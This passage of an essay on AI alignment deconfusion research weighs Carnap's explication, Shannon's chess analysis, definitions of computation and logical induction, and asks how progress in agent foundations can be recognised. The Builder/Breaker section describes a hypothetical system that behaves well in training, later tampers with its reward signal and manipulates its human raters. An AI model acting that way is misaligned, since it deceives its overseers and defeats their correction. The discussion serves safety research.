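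The requirements often conflict. People once counted whales as fish, so a definition of "fish" that included whales would have been more similar to the old concept. Biologists excluded whales because the resulting concept was more useful to them, and Carnap approved. Exactness can also conflict with fruitfulness. Carnap accepted that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical version, in which case a rough ranking would be more useful than a number. Simplicity mattered least to him, and he used it mainly to choose between definitions that met the other requirements equally well.

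Dutilh Novaes and Reck consider the conflict between similarity and fruitfulness a paradox that affects all formalisation. A formal concept that matches the informal one in every respect adds little to it, but one that departs from it may no longer be about the same thing. Peter Strawson raised the second problem in 1963, when he objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that the original problem often arose from imprecise language, in which case dropping it is no loss.

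This reply works better for philosophy than for AI, because defining "goal" in a way that makes theorems easy to prove but leaves out some dangerous behaviour does not remove the danger. However, Carnap thought a concept could have several explications for different purposes, so researchers who want to predict an AI's behaviour may need a different definition of "agent" from researchers who want to design one.

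### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Unbounded analysis means asking how a program would solve a problem if it had unlimited computing power, to separate gaps in understanding from practical limits. The standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about a supposed chess-playing machine and argued, correctly, that someone was hiding inside it, partly because he thought no machine could play chess. In the passage *Unbounded analysis* quotes, he reasoned that wheels and gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent is free to do anything. Poe had found the real difficulty, which is the number of ways a game can continue, but he was wrong to think it put chess beyond machines.

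*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains how a machine could in principle play perfectly. The machine considers every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends. Every line does end, because the rules limit how long a game can go on without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from the finished games, which score +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. A position with White to move gets the highest score White can reach from it, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest score Black can reach, so the calculation accounts for anything the opponent might do. When the machine has worked back to the current position, it picks the move with the best score for its side.

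No computer could carry this out. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10<sup>120</sup>. At a million lines of play per second, calculating the first move would take about 10<sup>106</sup> years (Shannon gave a looser bound of "over 10<sup>90</sup>").

Shannon spent most of the paper on a practical alternative. The machine looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches by a rough formula, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small adjustments for things like weak pawns. It then works backwards exactly as before. The perfect method showed programmers what the rough scores were approximating and how to use them, but not how to search quickly. Faster search required further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot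 affect the result. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years after the paper.

Chess is a favourable example because practical chess programs kept the structure of the ideal program. Sorting is a less favourable example. A program could sort a list by trying every possible order, but knowing this would hardly help anyone find a fast method.

The useful cases for alignment are those where people can't describe even a hopelessly slow solution. *MIRI's Approach* gives the example of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the goal were a high score from an indestructible box, researchers could write a version of AIXI, which needs to know only what score each of its hypotheses predicts, not how the hypothesis works. But the program isn't given a score for the amount of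 diamond in the world. It would have to look inside its hypotheses to find the carbon atoms, and still be able to find them after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write that part, so a faster computer would not have helped.

*Unbounded analysis* suggests testing for such gaps by asking "Can I write code yet?" An outline of the program on a whiteboard is enough. A theorist could write a formal-looking paper about chess with a symbol for the ideal goodness of a move, and realize only when trying to program that part that they don't know how to calculate it.

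People can fool themselves even with this test in mind. They can hide the difficulty in an extra term. For example, the standard theory of an ideal agent assumes that the agent's actions cannot damage its own hardware, and someone could add a term for the value of actions that do, without saying how to calculate it. They can also simplify the problem until the hard part is gone. Someone might propose that an agent decide whether to trust its successor by simulating it exactly, which assumes away the difficulty that Vingean reflection is about. The remedy is to turn this objection into a new condition, that the agent must be able to approve its successor without predicting its every action. If a paper was very easy to write, it may contain one of these mistakes.

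### Three definitions of calculation

The theory of computation went through most of the procedure in about ten years. Mathematicians could always recognise a mechanical method, such as long division, and for most purposes they needed no definition. They gained a reason to want one in 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given statement of logic is valid. Anyone who found such a method could present it without defining the term, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition of what counts as a method.

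One natural candidate was the primitive recursive functions, which are built up from counting by repeating simpler steps a number of times fixed in advance. They include addition, multiplication and nearly everything else in everyday arithmetic. But also in 1928, Ackermann published a function that grows too fast to be primitive recursive, even though anyone can calculate it by following simple rules.

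A short argument shows that no definition of the same general kind could have worked. Suppose a definition comes with a mechanical list of functions *f*<sub>0</sub>, *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of which gives an answer for every whole number. Now define a new function:

*g(n) = f<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1*

To calculate *g(n)*, a person finds the function numbered *n*, applies it to *n* and adds 1. But *g* differs from *f*<sub>0</sub> at 0, from *f*<sub>1</sub> at 1, and so on, so it is not on the list. Therefore no definition can both cover every calculable function and come with a mechanical list of functions that always give an answer. Logicians gave up the second condition by allowing procedures that sometimes run for ever. *f<sub>n</sub>(n)* may then have no value, which removes the contradiction.

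By 1936 they had three definitions of this more permissive kind. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined the general recursive functions by equations, such as *x + 0 = x* and *x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1* for addition. In Alonzo Church's lambda calculus everything is a function, including numbers. The number 3 is the instruction to do something three times, so adding 2 and 3 means doing it three times and then twice more. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a paper tape, following a finite table of rules. To add 2 and 3, written as two groups of strokes with a one-square gap between them, the machine can fill the gap with a stroke and erase one from the end.

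Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that the three definitions cover the same functions by showing how to translate calculations from one system into another. Church and Turing each also proved that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist.

When such different definitions agree, they have probably captured something important, but they could all have left out the same thing. In 1934 Gödel found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, but Turing's work later persuaded him. Turing had started from what a person can do with pencil and paper, taking in a few symbols at a time while in one of a limited number of states of mind. Nobody has since found a function that people can calculate mechanically but a Turing machine cannot. The definition and the argument about *g* have been distilled so far that students now learn both in a lecture or two.

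Even this definition differs somewhat from the old concept. A method that takes 10<sup>106</sup> years still counts as "effective", so perfect chess is effectively calculable although nobody will ever calculate it. Theorists accepted this because any time limit would have been arbitrary, and they later developed a separate theory of which calculations are feasible.

Alex Altair uses computation as a model for his own research in *Agent Foundations*. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked out the theory of computation without transistors if they had believed the world depended on it. Archimedes probably could not have, because nothing in his experience would have led him to the idea of a computing machine. One critic commented that computation may be exceptional in having such a neat theory.

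### Builder and Breaker

Ackermann's function refuted a definition that failed to cover it. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Demski describes a method of deliberately searching for such cases, adapted from a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. A Builder argues that some plan is safe and states the argument's assumptions. A Breaker looks for a case that makes an assumption implausible, or one where the assumptions hold and the result is still bad. The Builder then repairs the argument, adds an assumption, or changes the plan, and the process repeats. Demski sees this as cooperation, because both players want a plan that works.

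His example is *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted to reward. Suppose the Builder proposes to reward a system for good behaviour until it wants to behave well. The Breaker answers that the rewards fit the goal of getting as much reward as possible just as well. A system with this goal could behave well throughout training and tamper with the signal later. The Builder might then borrow an idea from Tom Everitt and colleagues, and let people rate situations that the system is not actually in. The raters could give a low rating to a situation in which the system tampers with its reward. The Breaker replies that the system could manipulate the raters.

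Demski notes that readers can easily mistake such counterexamples for predictions. The Breaker claims only that reward signals cannot rule out wireheading. A plan that relied on systems to wirehead would be about as bad as one that assumed they never would.

A counterexample may not matter if it is unlikely enough. If the Builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, the chance of being wrong is about one in 1,000, which may be too high for a plan that human survival depends on. With a billion coins, the chance is so small that the Builder can ignore the Breaker's objection.

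Alex Turner objected in the comments that the game pushes people to give up simple plans because of speculative dangers, until they are exploring a small, strange set of complicated ones. He suspected that a network early in training would not yet represent its own training process in detail. If the first rewards taught it to care about diamonds, that might stop it from ever coming to care about reward itself. Turner wanted researchers to ask which training conditions would make this happen, and he believed experiments could help answer that. Demski agreed that running a test is a fair move for the Builder, but admitted a bias against such tests because he didn't see how to apply their results confidently to much more capable systems. Some part of a large enough network, for instance, might model the training process from the start. Turner conceded that he was criticising how people had usually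 played the game, in his experience, and not the game itself.

By the end, Turner and Demski's dispute about wireheading had narrowed to a question about what "simple" means. Turner expected training to favour networks that do not model the training process, because they are simpler. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded such modelling would come close to solving the problem of systems that hide their real goals. But he doubted that either the length of the shortest program or the size of the smallest circuit would exclude it. He thinks researchers should choose what to deconfuse in this way, by noticing which unclear words keep coming up when people try to make a plan work.

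Demski also uses the game to question Wentworth's search for True Names, concepts that survive any amount of optimisation. He finds that requirement too restrictive and offers *quantilizers* as a counterexample. A quantilizer ranks the available plans and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth, so no plan is more than ten times as likely as it would be in a random choice from all of them. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 was a worthless sham with the highest rating. This quantilizer would pick a sham 1 per cent of the time however many plans there were, and its plans would be worth about 9.4 out of 10 on average, whereas taking the top-rated of 10,000 plans yields almost nothing. Narrowing the selection too far removes the protection, but the theory specifies the limit. The protection also depends on a random plan being fairly safe to begin with.

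### When to formalise

Demski expects the game to begin with informal plans and become more formal as objections get more technical. Shimi worried about people who skip the informal stage. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (August 2021), Shimi, a former theoretical computer scientist, writes that he longed for equations whenever an informal argument failed. He would write down a hasty definition and study its properties without properly checking that it matched the idea he cared about. Wentworth pointed out to him that he had done this with a definition of "goal-directedness". Shimi had also written a post arguing that he could clarify goal-directedness without considering what people needed the concept for, but he later decided that he was wrong.

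A related mistake is to judge a definition by qualities admired in mathematics, such as elegance, generality and advanced tools. Shimi observed that most of the best formal work in alignment uses fairly basic mathematics. Turner's account of power-seeking relies on simple symmetry arguments, and Scott Garrabrant's account of time and causality uses sets and elementary probability. Kosoy's theory of learning, which draws on more advanced mathematics, may be an exception. Shimi prefers an accurate definition to an elegant one that leaves out a crucial detail.

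His remedies mostly involve looking for failures. One is to imagine that a definition has failed and work out where it went wrong. Shimi did this by searching for cases where his formal account of goals barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. Another is to build several simple models that contradict one another, so that nobody can settle on a favourite. Garrabrant deliberately keeps his ideas vague until they reach a final form. Wentworth recommends formalising a concept for one application at a time and then trying to unify the results. A commenter compared this to locating a point on a map, and advised using at least three applications that differ as much as possible. Shimi added that people trained in philosophy or social science may need the opposite advice, since they tend to formalise too little.

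The "Can I write code yet?" test seems to conflict with Shimi's warning, since it involves trying to write a program before the idea is clear. Shimi debated the issue with a reader later that month in the comments on another of his posts, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. The reader argued that anyone who has truly deconfused a concept should be able to formalise it without much further effort, and that failure to do so is a warning sign. Shimi replied that researchers had got a lot of value from concepts with no complete formal definition, such as deception by an AI system. The reader answered that even a premature formalism can be worth producing, as a check on whether its author understands the concept as well as they think. Shimi eventually agreed that a totally deconfused concept should have a mathematical model or a program, but still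 held that many uses don't require that much clarity.

They could agree partly because the reader counted a deconfusion as complete only when it reached this point, which made the claim true "almost by definition". The history of biology supports both of them. Naturalists used Darwin's idea of natural selection productively for about sixty years before Ronald Fisher and others gave it a mathematical theory. But that theory also cleared up a real confusion, since Darwin had never satisfactorily explained why interbreeding would not dilute useful variations over generations. A formal theory also may not be final. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, cited Judea Pearl's theory of causality as a successful deconfusion, and Shimi pointed out that Garrabrant's work had since cast doubt on some of its assumptions.

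Shimi also thought that prestige encourages people to formalise too early, because formal work looks more serious than the intuitions behind it. He said that MIRI's example had led him and people he mentored to believe that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment at all. Bensinger said that MIRI's aim had always been deconfusion, but that it had done a terrible job of explaining this. By his account, its researchers had tried to sketch how to align a powerful AI, immediately run into awkward problems such as self-reference, and wanted to get these out of the way quickly.

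Shimi's testimony is good evidence that some newcomers felt pressure to learn advanced mathematics, but weaker evidence that early formalisation made anyone's research worse. His own definition of goal-directedness is more direct evidence of that, although arguing about it prompted Wentworth to write a useful post on the dangers of ad hoc mathematical definitions.

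## The criteria for recognising progress

Progress in conceptual work is usually harder to recognise than progress in engineering, where one can test whether a bridge carries its load. Shimi, for example, thought he had made progress on goal-directedness until Wentworth pointed out that he had formalised it too hastily. Researchers and their critics have suggested seven other signs that people understand a concept better than they did. MIRI's 2018 update mentions most of them in passing while explaining why MIRI's staff were excited about their work.

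### Answers, obstacles and predictions

MIRI gave the most weight to answering questions that nobody could previously answer even in principle. Soares's example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He cared less about the algorithm or any particular theorem than about the fact that nobody could write down any theory of how to do this a few years earlier. He regarded the logical induction paper as evidence that its authors had become less confused, and did not expect machine-learning researchers to use it.

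However, a first answer shows progress only if people have already agreed on conditions that a good answer must meet. For example, a rule that gives every unsettled statement a probability of one half always yields a number, but nobody would call it progress. If nobody has calculated a particular digit of π, the rule gives a probability of one half to each of the ten statements that the digit is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9. Exactly one of these statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but under this rule they add up to 5.

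Deconfusion researchers often haven't agreed on what would count as a solution. Wentworth argued in *Open problems create paradigms* that defining a problem means setting it up so that anyone who understands it can recognise a solution. He thought 50 researchers would probably disagree about whether a proposed answer to one of the problems of embedded agency solved it, although Demski and Garrabrant had brought them much closer to agreement. Without such agreement, researchers can adjust the question until it fits the answer they have.

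Progress is easier to verify when it takes the form of an impossibility theorem. When Church and Turing proved that there is no mechanical method of the kind Hilbert wanted for deciding whether a logical statement is provable, anyone could check the proof, and people could stop looking for the method. But people may think a theorem rules out more than it does. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no "hidden variables", meaning unobserved properties that settle the result of each measurement in advance, could lie behind quantum mechanics. Many physicists considered the matter closed. But the proof ruled out only theories in which the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when the quantities cannot be measured together. Grete Hermann objected to this assumption in 1935, and in 1952 David Bohm produced a hidden-variable theory that did not satisfy it.

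Critics most often ask instead that a concept predict something about real systems. In the comments on *Agent Foundations*, one reader told Altair that without experiments he had no way to find out that a theory was wrong for the problem. The same reader added that success stories about abstract mathematics are cherry-picked, and another replied that people forget most experiments too. Successful prediction is strong evidence, but a theory can predict well and still be badly wrong. Ptolemy's system put the Earth at the centre, yet astronomers used it to predict the positions of the planets for over a thousand years. Predictions that hold for today's AI models may also fail for later ones.

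### Agreement, connections and new questions

The definitions of computation by Gödel, Church and Turing are the best-known case of independent definitions that turned out to agree. Such agreement is impressive only if the definitions really are independent. Researchers who read the same forum, learned from the same textbooks and comment on one another's drafts may well arrive at similar definitions even if they all made the same mistake.

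Definitions can also agree only under unrealistic conditions. For example, a message might be said to contain information about a secret if it narrows down what the secret could be, or if a reader could work out something about the secret from it. These definitions are equivalent for a reader with unlimited computing power, but not for a real eavesdropper who intercepts a message encrypted with a modern public-key system. The message and the published key together determine the secret completely, but the eavesdropper cannot extract it in any reasonable time. This matters for agent foundations because so much of the work starts by assuming unlimited computing power.

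Soares also took encouragement from connections between lines of research that had seemed unrelated. While working mainly on MIRI's new projects, he came across a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how agents can trust their successors. A result from one area had helped solve a problem in another, which is better evidence of progress than a resemblance between two theories, since almost any two subjects resemble each other when described abstractly enough.

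Plate tectonics is a clearer example. It explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, the position of mountain ranges, and the Wallace line, which separates mainly Asian from mainly Australasian animals in Indonesia. In a dialogue with Alex Altair about how chaos theory became a field, Elizabeth said plate tectonics succeeded because geologists could use information about one of these things to make correct predictions about another. She hoped chaos theory would do the same for the weather, eye movements and dripping taps, but admitted that it might not pick out a real category.

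MIRI thought its new work had begun to "give out its own guideposts", meaning that each result suggested what to do next. As evidence, Soares said that MIRI had previously hired only people whose sense of what was worth studying closely matched its own, but could now relax that rule because the work provided more direction. He added that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die out soon. Two years later, MIRI reported that these new directions had largely failed. The results probably did suggest next steps, but research can keep producing interesting questions without getting closer to its goal.

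Logical induction may have the opposite problem. A commenter on *Open problems create paradigms* thought it had completely solved an important open problem, but in a way that did not seem to help anyone make further progress. It would then be a success if judged by whether it answered a question, but a disappointment if judged by whether it generated new work. A researcher who can choose between these criteria after the fact will usually find one that the work meets.

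### Passing the insight on

The last of MIRI's signs of progress is that an insight spreads beyond the people who had it. Soares recalled that in 1998 even serious thinkers about AI risk, including his colleagues, said things that now sound confused, such as that the economy is already superintelligent, that a machine clever enough to kill people would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't, or that people could just unplug it. By 2018, he wrote, a 14-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He noted that many machine-learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after its main proponents had sorted out their own ideas.

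That timing fits his account, but it fits another explanation equally well. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, just as neural networks were improving rapidly, and scientists may have paid attention because the technology had started to work. Ideas also spread for reasons unrelated to their clarity.

Evidence about MIRI's technical concepts is less favourable. Soares said he repeatedly found deep misunderstandings when he talked to people who had tried to work out MIRI's motives from its papers. LessWrong had a similar problem with a feature that let researchers post open questions for volunteers to answer. Ruby, who worked on the site, reported in a comment on *Open problems create paradigms* that full-time researchers had not managed to hand over parts of their work this way. This was in large part because a volunteer might need months or years of study to understand why a question mattered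 and what sort of answer would help.

A stricter test would be to teach the concept to several people separately, give them an unfamiliar case and see whether they reach the same answer. For example, students who have learned what a Turing machine is will agree about whether a given machine halts after ten steps. Whether they feel they understand is much less informative. In the dialogue with Elizabeth, Altair said that people are notorious for feeling deconfused even when their beliefs make no sense. He still thought reducing confusion is often useful even when it yields no predictions, mainly because better ideas speed up research.

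### Why outsiders find progress hard to see

In 2018 MIRI acknowledged that people would have to judge its work "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would consider the work academically interesting but of no practical use. He said MIRI had long-term models of which short-term achievements indicate progress.

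A demonstration lets people judge work they don't understand. Someone who knows nothing about aerodynamics can see that an aeroplane has taken off. An abstract argument convinces only those who can follow it, and in a small field most people who have spent years learning to do so already think the research is worthwhile. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as inane without the concept of deconfusion, but that with it they looked like a direct attempt on the critical problem. An outsider who doubts the concept will therefore find very little in the results to change their mind.

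MIRI made progress harder to judge when it decided in the same update to keep most new results private. One reason was its fear that some insights would help people build more powerful AI. It conceded that donors would find it more difficult to tell whether the work deserved support, and that its researchers would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. Outsiders could not examine even the abstract arguments in the private work.

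Progress can also be hard to recognise in hindsight. In a footnote, Soares complained that no AI journal or conference had a place for announcing that researchers used to be confused about something and could now say something true about it. He thought this was partly because the true thing usually sounds obvious once someone has said it. He apologised that his own academic papers did not explain well what he had been confused about beforehand.

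Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and told another group nothing. People who were given an ending rated it as more likely, based on the facts in the account, than people who were told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending. Similarly, a reader who meets a clear definition of confirmation or computation will tend to underestimate how hard it was to find.

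A result can also sound obvious because it is obvious. Researchers who say that their best work looks trivial afterwards may be right, but researchers whose work is trivial could say the same. A record of what people believed beforehand would help distinguish the two cases. Soares's list of confused remarks from 1998 is such a record, although he compiled it twenty years later from memory. It would be more convincing if researchers wrote down a question in advance, together with the conflicting answers that capable people gave to it, and then checked whether the new concept settled the conflict. This would take little effort and wouldn't require a working system.

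### What "pre-paradigmatic" means for standards

Researchers often call agent foundations pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed concepts, problems or standards of success. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to a passage quoted under *Open problems create paradigms*, a paradigm in his sense begins with an achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of scientists away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. These scientists then share rules and standards. Before such an achievement, they disagree about what counts as good work as well as about the answers, so none of the seven criteria has the authority of an established method.

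Kuhn wrote mostly about shifts from one paradigm to another. Altair suspects that a field's first paradigm might form differently, and that chaos theory and agent foundations both resemble mathematics more than physics. Physicists can check a theory of falling apples by dropping apples, but no such experiment could check whether Turing had correctly defined an "effective method". Altair expects a paradigm for agent foundations to arrive when someone publishes a framework and its readers agree that the author has got it right, as readers did with Turing's machines and Shannon's theory of information.

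Readers had more than a feeling to go on in both cases. Turing's definition matched its rivals. Shannon set out a few conditions that any measure of information should satisfy, such as that a choice made in two stages should contain as much information as the same choice made all at once. Picking one of four equally likely cards, for example, should count the same as tossing a coin twice. He then proved that only one formula meets the conditions, apart from the choice of unit:

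*H = −Σ p · log p*

With logarithms to base 2, both the cards and the coins give 2 bits. Shannon also used the formula to prove how much information a noisy telephone line can carry, and engineers could compare that result with real equipment. Agreement among readers would have been worth much less without the theorems and uses that came with it.

Chaos theory also complicates the contrast between explaining and predicting. According to Altair, people had noticed that some simple equations produced behaviour that seemed half predictable, and the concept of chaos let them understand which systems are predictable at all. For example, when the rule that turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into 4*x*(1 − *x*) is applied repeatedly, a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average. Someone who knows the starting value to one part in a million can therefore forecast about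 20 steps, since doubling 20 times multiplies an error by about a million. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps. The concept lets people make a testable prediction about how far ahead they can forecast, even though it does not improve any single forecast.

Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion yet. Altair answered "Oh, no", and explained that he was describing what success would look like. The Dovetail wiki likewise says that researchers have not yet managed to define the formal objects they have in mind, because people are still too confused about how to think about them. Soares had been more positive about logical induction, but he claimed only that MIRI was a little less confused than before.

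Some people conclude that the field should not have to meet ordinary standards yet. *What's next for the field of agent foundations* includes the argument that demanding quick feedback and a clear path to usefulness from all research is a mistake, because many great scientists worked without them. Insisting on narrow, concrete problems before people know what they are talking about could produce the wrong kind of theory. This is reasonable advice for a researcher choosing what to think about, but it is too weak a standard for judging the results, since many scientists who achieved nothing also worked without feedback.

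A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* argued that an individual scientist should usually ask whether an idea brings them closer to understanding what is happening. Outsiders will watch for solved problems, because groups find it much easier to agree that something now works than to agree about its nature. The commenter therefore advised scientists to pursue understanding but occasionally consider whether their ideas will solve a problem that other people recognise. One idea can clear up a confusion that everyone shares, as happened with computation, but the commenter thought this was rare.

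The post proposes judging a body of work partly by whether it will lead to better paradigms. Its author asked Wentworth whether natural abstraction, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, was a good paradigm for alignment. Wentworth said no, but expected it to lead to something closer to the right one. He guessed that the right one was perhaps three paradigms away.

This is a sensible goal, and history has examples. The phlogiston theory of burning was false, but chemists who believed it did experiments that helped Lavoisier replace it. The criterion is of little use for deciding what to fund now, because nobody in 1770 could have counted the steps to modern chemistry, and the post acknowledges that people may be unable to judge this accurately. Another comment suggests asking whether the work would still be valuable if its main assumptions turned out to be wrong,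 which researchers can answer sooner. Work designed to reveal its own mistakes can lead to a better paradigm without anyone foreseeing it.

Wyeth doubts that the field is pre-paradigmatic. In *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), he points out that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents. He thinks the phrase in his title works partly as a signal of belonging to a certain research culture, and he sees about a 65 per cent chance that it misdescribes the state of knowledge. Richard Ngo replied that the phrase means something different. He thinks the field has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, whose anomalies suggest that a better one can be found.

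This difference affects which standards apply. If there is no paradigm, researchers have to agree on what a solution would look like before they can recognise one. If expected utility maximisation is the paradigm, the standard is more definite, because a new theory should explain the anomalies and, as another reader argued, reduce to the old theory when the agent has unlimited computing power. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warned Wyeth's side that a biologist, after Linnaeus classified the species, might have thought the main confusion about life was over, unable to imagine evolution or how genes regulate one another. The feeling of *not* being confused is therefore no more reliable than the feeling of having just been deconfused.

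### Applying the criteria to Lacan

Ian Sperber, who made the comparison with Jacques Lacan in June 2026, had studied French philosophy at university. When he began reading about functional decision theory and similar topics, he felt that he was learning about alignment but had trouble identifying the chain of assumptions behind each argument. He objected that researchers often argue through metaphors and build new theories on earlier ones without checking how any of them connects to reality. He also thought that authors had come to treat labelling an idea in a post as speculative as permission to say anything.

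Lacan's theory is a useful test of the criteria, because a good set should distinguish it from Turing's, and several of the criteria do this poorly. Lacan passed his ideas to many followers, some of whom found them illuminating. He connected Freud's psychoanalysis with the linguistics of Ferdinand de Saussure, and his work left readers with many further questions. Without stricter tests, his theory would do well on transfer, connections and guideposts, though it would do badly on proofs, prediction, and convergence with people who had not learned from him.

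Sperber's main example from alignment was Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries", which he liked in its informal version. Critch began with cases such as an employee who keeps work separate from private life. He later defined a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once someone knows the state *B* of the blanket, learning about the outside *O* tells them nothing more about the inside *I*:

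*P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) · P(O | B)*

Real boundaries leak, so Critch required this to hold only approximately. Sperber worried that the mathematics made an inherently approximate idea look more precise than it is, and asked whether it had brought anyone closer to an understanding they could explain to others.

Active inference, a theory of how brains and other systems act, also uses Markov blankets to mark the edge of an agent. This agreement is weak evidence for the definition because both borrowed the tool from statistics. The definition's formality alone doesn't count for or against it. It would meet the criteria better if people who had learned it agreed about where the boundary lies in an unfamiliar system, or if it predicted which interventions would damage the system.

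Readers raised two main objections to the essay. One reader said that it accused the field of both too little rigour and too much concern with rigour. Another suggested that Sperber should have chosen between comparing the field to analytic philosophy, if its formalism has lost touch with reality, and to continental philosophy, if its arguments are vague. Readers also asked for more examples, and one listed work by Kosoy, Turner, Wentworth and others that does not rest on loose metaphors or on ideas borrowed without question. Sperber accepted that his examples could be better and said he had not meant to attack agent foundations as such. He wanted researchers to state their assumptions, ideally as axioms.

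The two complaints can both be true. *Rigour from rules* (Landsman, 2025) attributes the rigour of mathematical physics to rules, including rules of inference and definitions that fix how a term such as "space" is used in a theory's models. Symbols without such rules are formal but not rigorous, which is the usual complaint about Lacan's algebra. That complaint applies poorly to Critch's Markov blankets, since the equation above has an exact meaning. Sperber's complaint about them is that an exact definition may not match the thing it is supposed to describe, which is a question of accuracy, not rigour.

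The danger of building theory on theory also depends on how reliable each step is. An informal argument with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right given the ones before, has only a 35 per cent chance of being right as a whole. Mathematicians can safely rely on thousands of steps because each step in a valid proof adds almost no chance of error. Sperber's criticism is therefore strongest against long informal arguments about how AI will behave, and weakest against the field's theorems, whose assumptions have to be explicit. With a theorem, the step most likely to go unexamined is the last one, applying a result about a mathematical agent to a real AI system.

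| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A question gets its first answer in principle | A method that meets conditions people agreed on beforehand | Researchers adjust the question to fit the answer |
| Independent definitions converge | Proof that definitions with different starting points pick out the same things | Shared training or tools; agreement only with unlimited computing power |
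| Unrelated lines of work connect | A result in one area solves a problem in another | The areas share only a vocabulary |
| A result generates its own next questions | Other people answer the questions and use the answers | The questions matter only within the theory |
| The insight passes to other people | Newcomers agree on unfamiliar cases, and are right | People pick up the words and the confidence |
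| An impossibility theorem rules out an approach | A checked proof whose assumptions fit the approach people would really use | People apply it beyond its assumptions |
| A concept predicts something about real systems | A correct prediction, made in advance, that rival theories do not make | A wrong theory can predict well; later systems may differ |

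## Logical induction as a worked case

Logical induction is a theory of logical uncertainty, the kind of doubt people have about a mathematical statement they have not had time to settle. It is one of the easiest of MIRI's deconfusion results to check, because "Logical Induction" gives exact definitions, an algorithm and proofs.

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will output. The output might depend on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case they need to look at the coin. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they could work out by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

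Probability theory handles the coin well, but its rules forbid doubt about the digit. One rule is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the digit is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense that the first statement cannot be true and the second false. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. The same argument applies to every provable statement, however long its proof. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. A natural fix is to apply the rule only after someone has proved the implication, but that leaves the original question of what probability to assign before then.

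The usual defence of the rules of probability does not help either. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people should obey the rules because a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which they are certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the other person does not can do the same, so people are safe from every possible bookmaker only if they know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

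The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker requirement, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplied one. The new requirement is only that bookmakers with limited computing power cannot win unlimited amounts from the reasoner.

### A stock market for mathematical statements

The theory treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30 per cent. The definition has four parts:

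- A *deductive process* is a slow source of proofs. By day *n* it has produced a finite set of sentences *D<sub>n</sub>*, and it never withdraws any. For example, *D<sub>n</sub>* might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters from the standard axioms for whole numbers.
- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. *P<sub>n</sub>(φ)* is the price of sentence *φ* on day *n*.
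- A *trader* is a sequence of strategies *T<sub>n</sub>*, each of which gives the number of shares to buy or sell on day *n* as a formula involving the prices so far. The formulas have to be continuous, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the order. A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out its strategy for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³.
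- A *plausible world* on day *n* labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in *D<sub>n</sub>* true. *PC(D<sub>n</sub>)* is the set of these worlds. They give traders' shares a range of possible values before anyone knows which sentences are true.

Let *W*(Σ<sub>i≤n</sub> *T<sub>i</sub>(P)*) be the value in world *W* of everything a trader has bought and sold by day *n*, after counting the money paid and received. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

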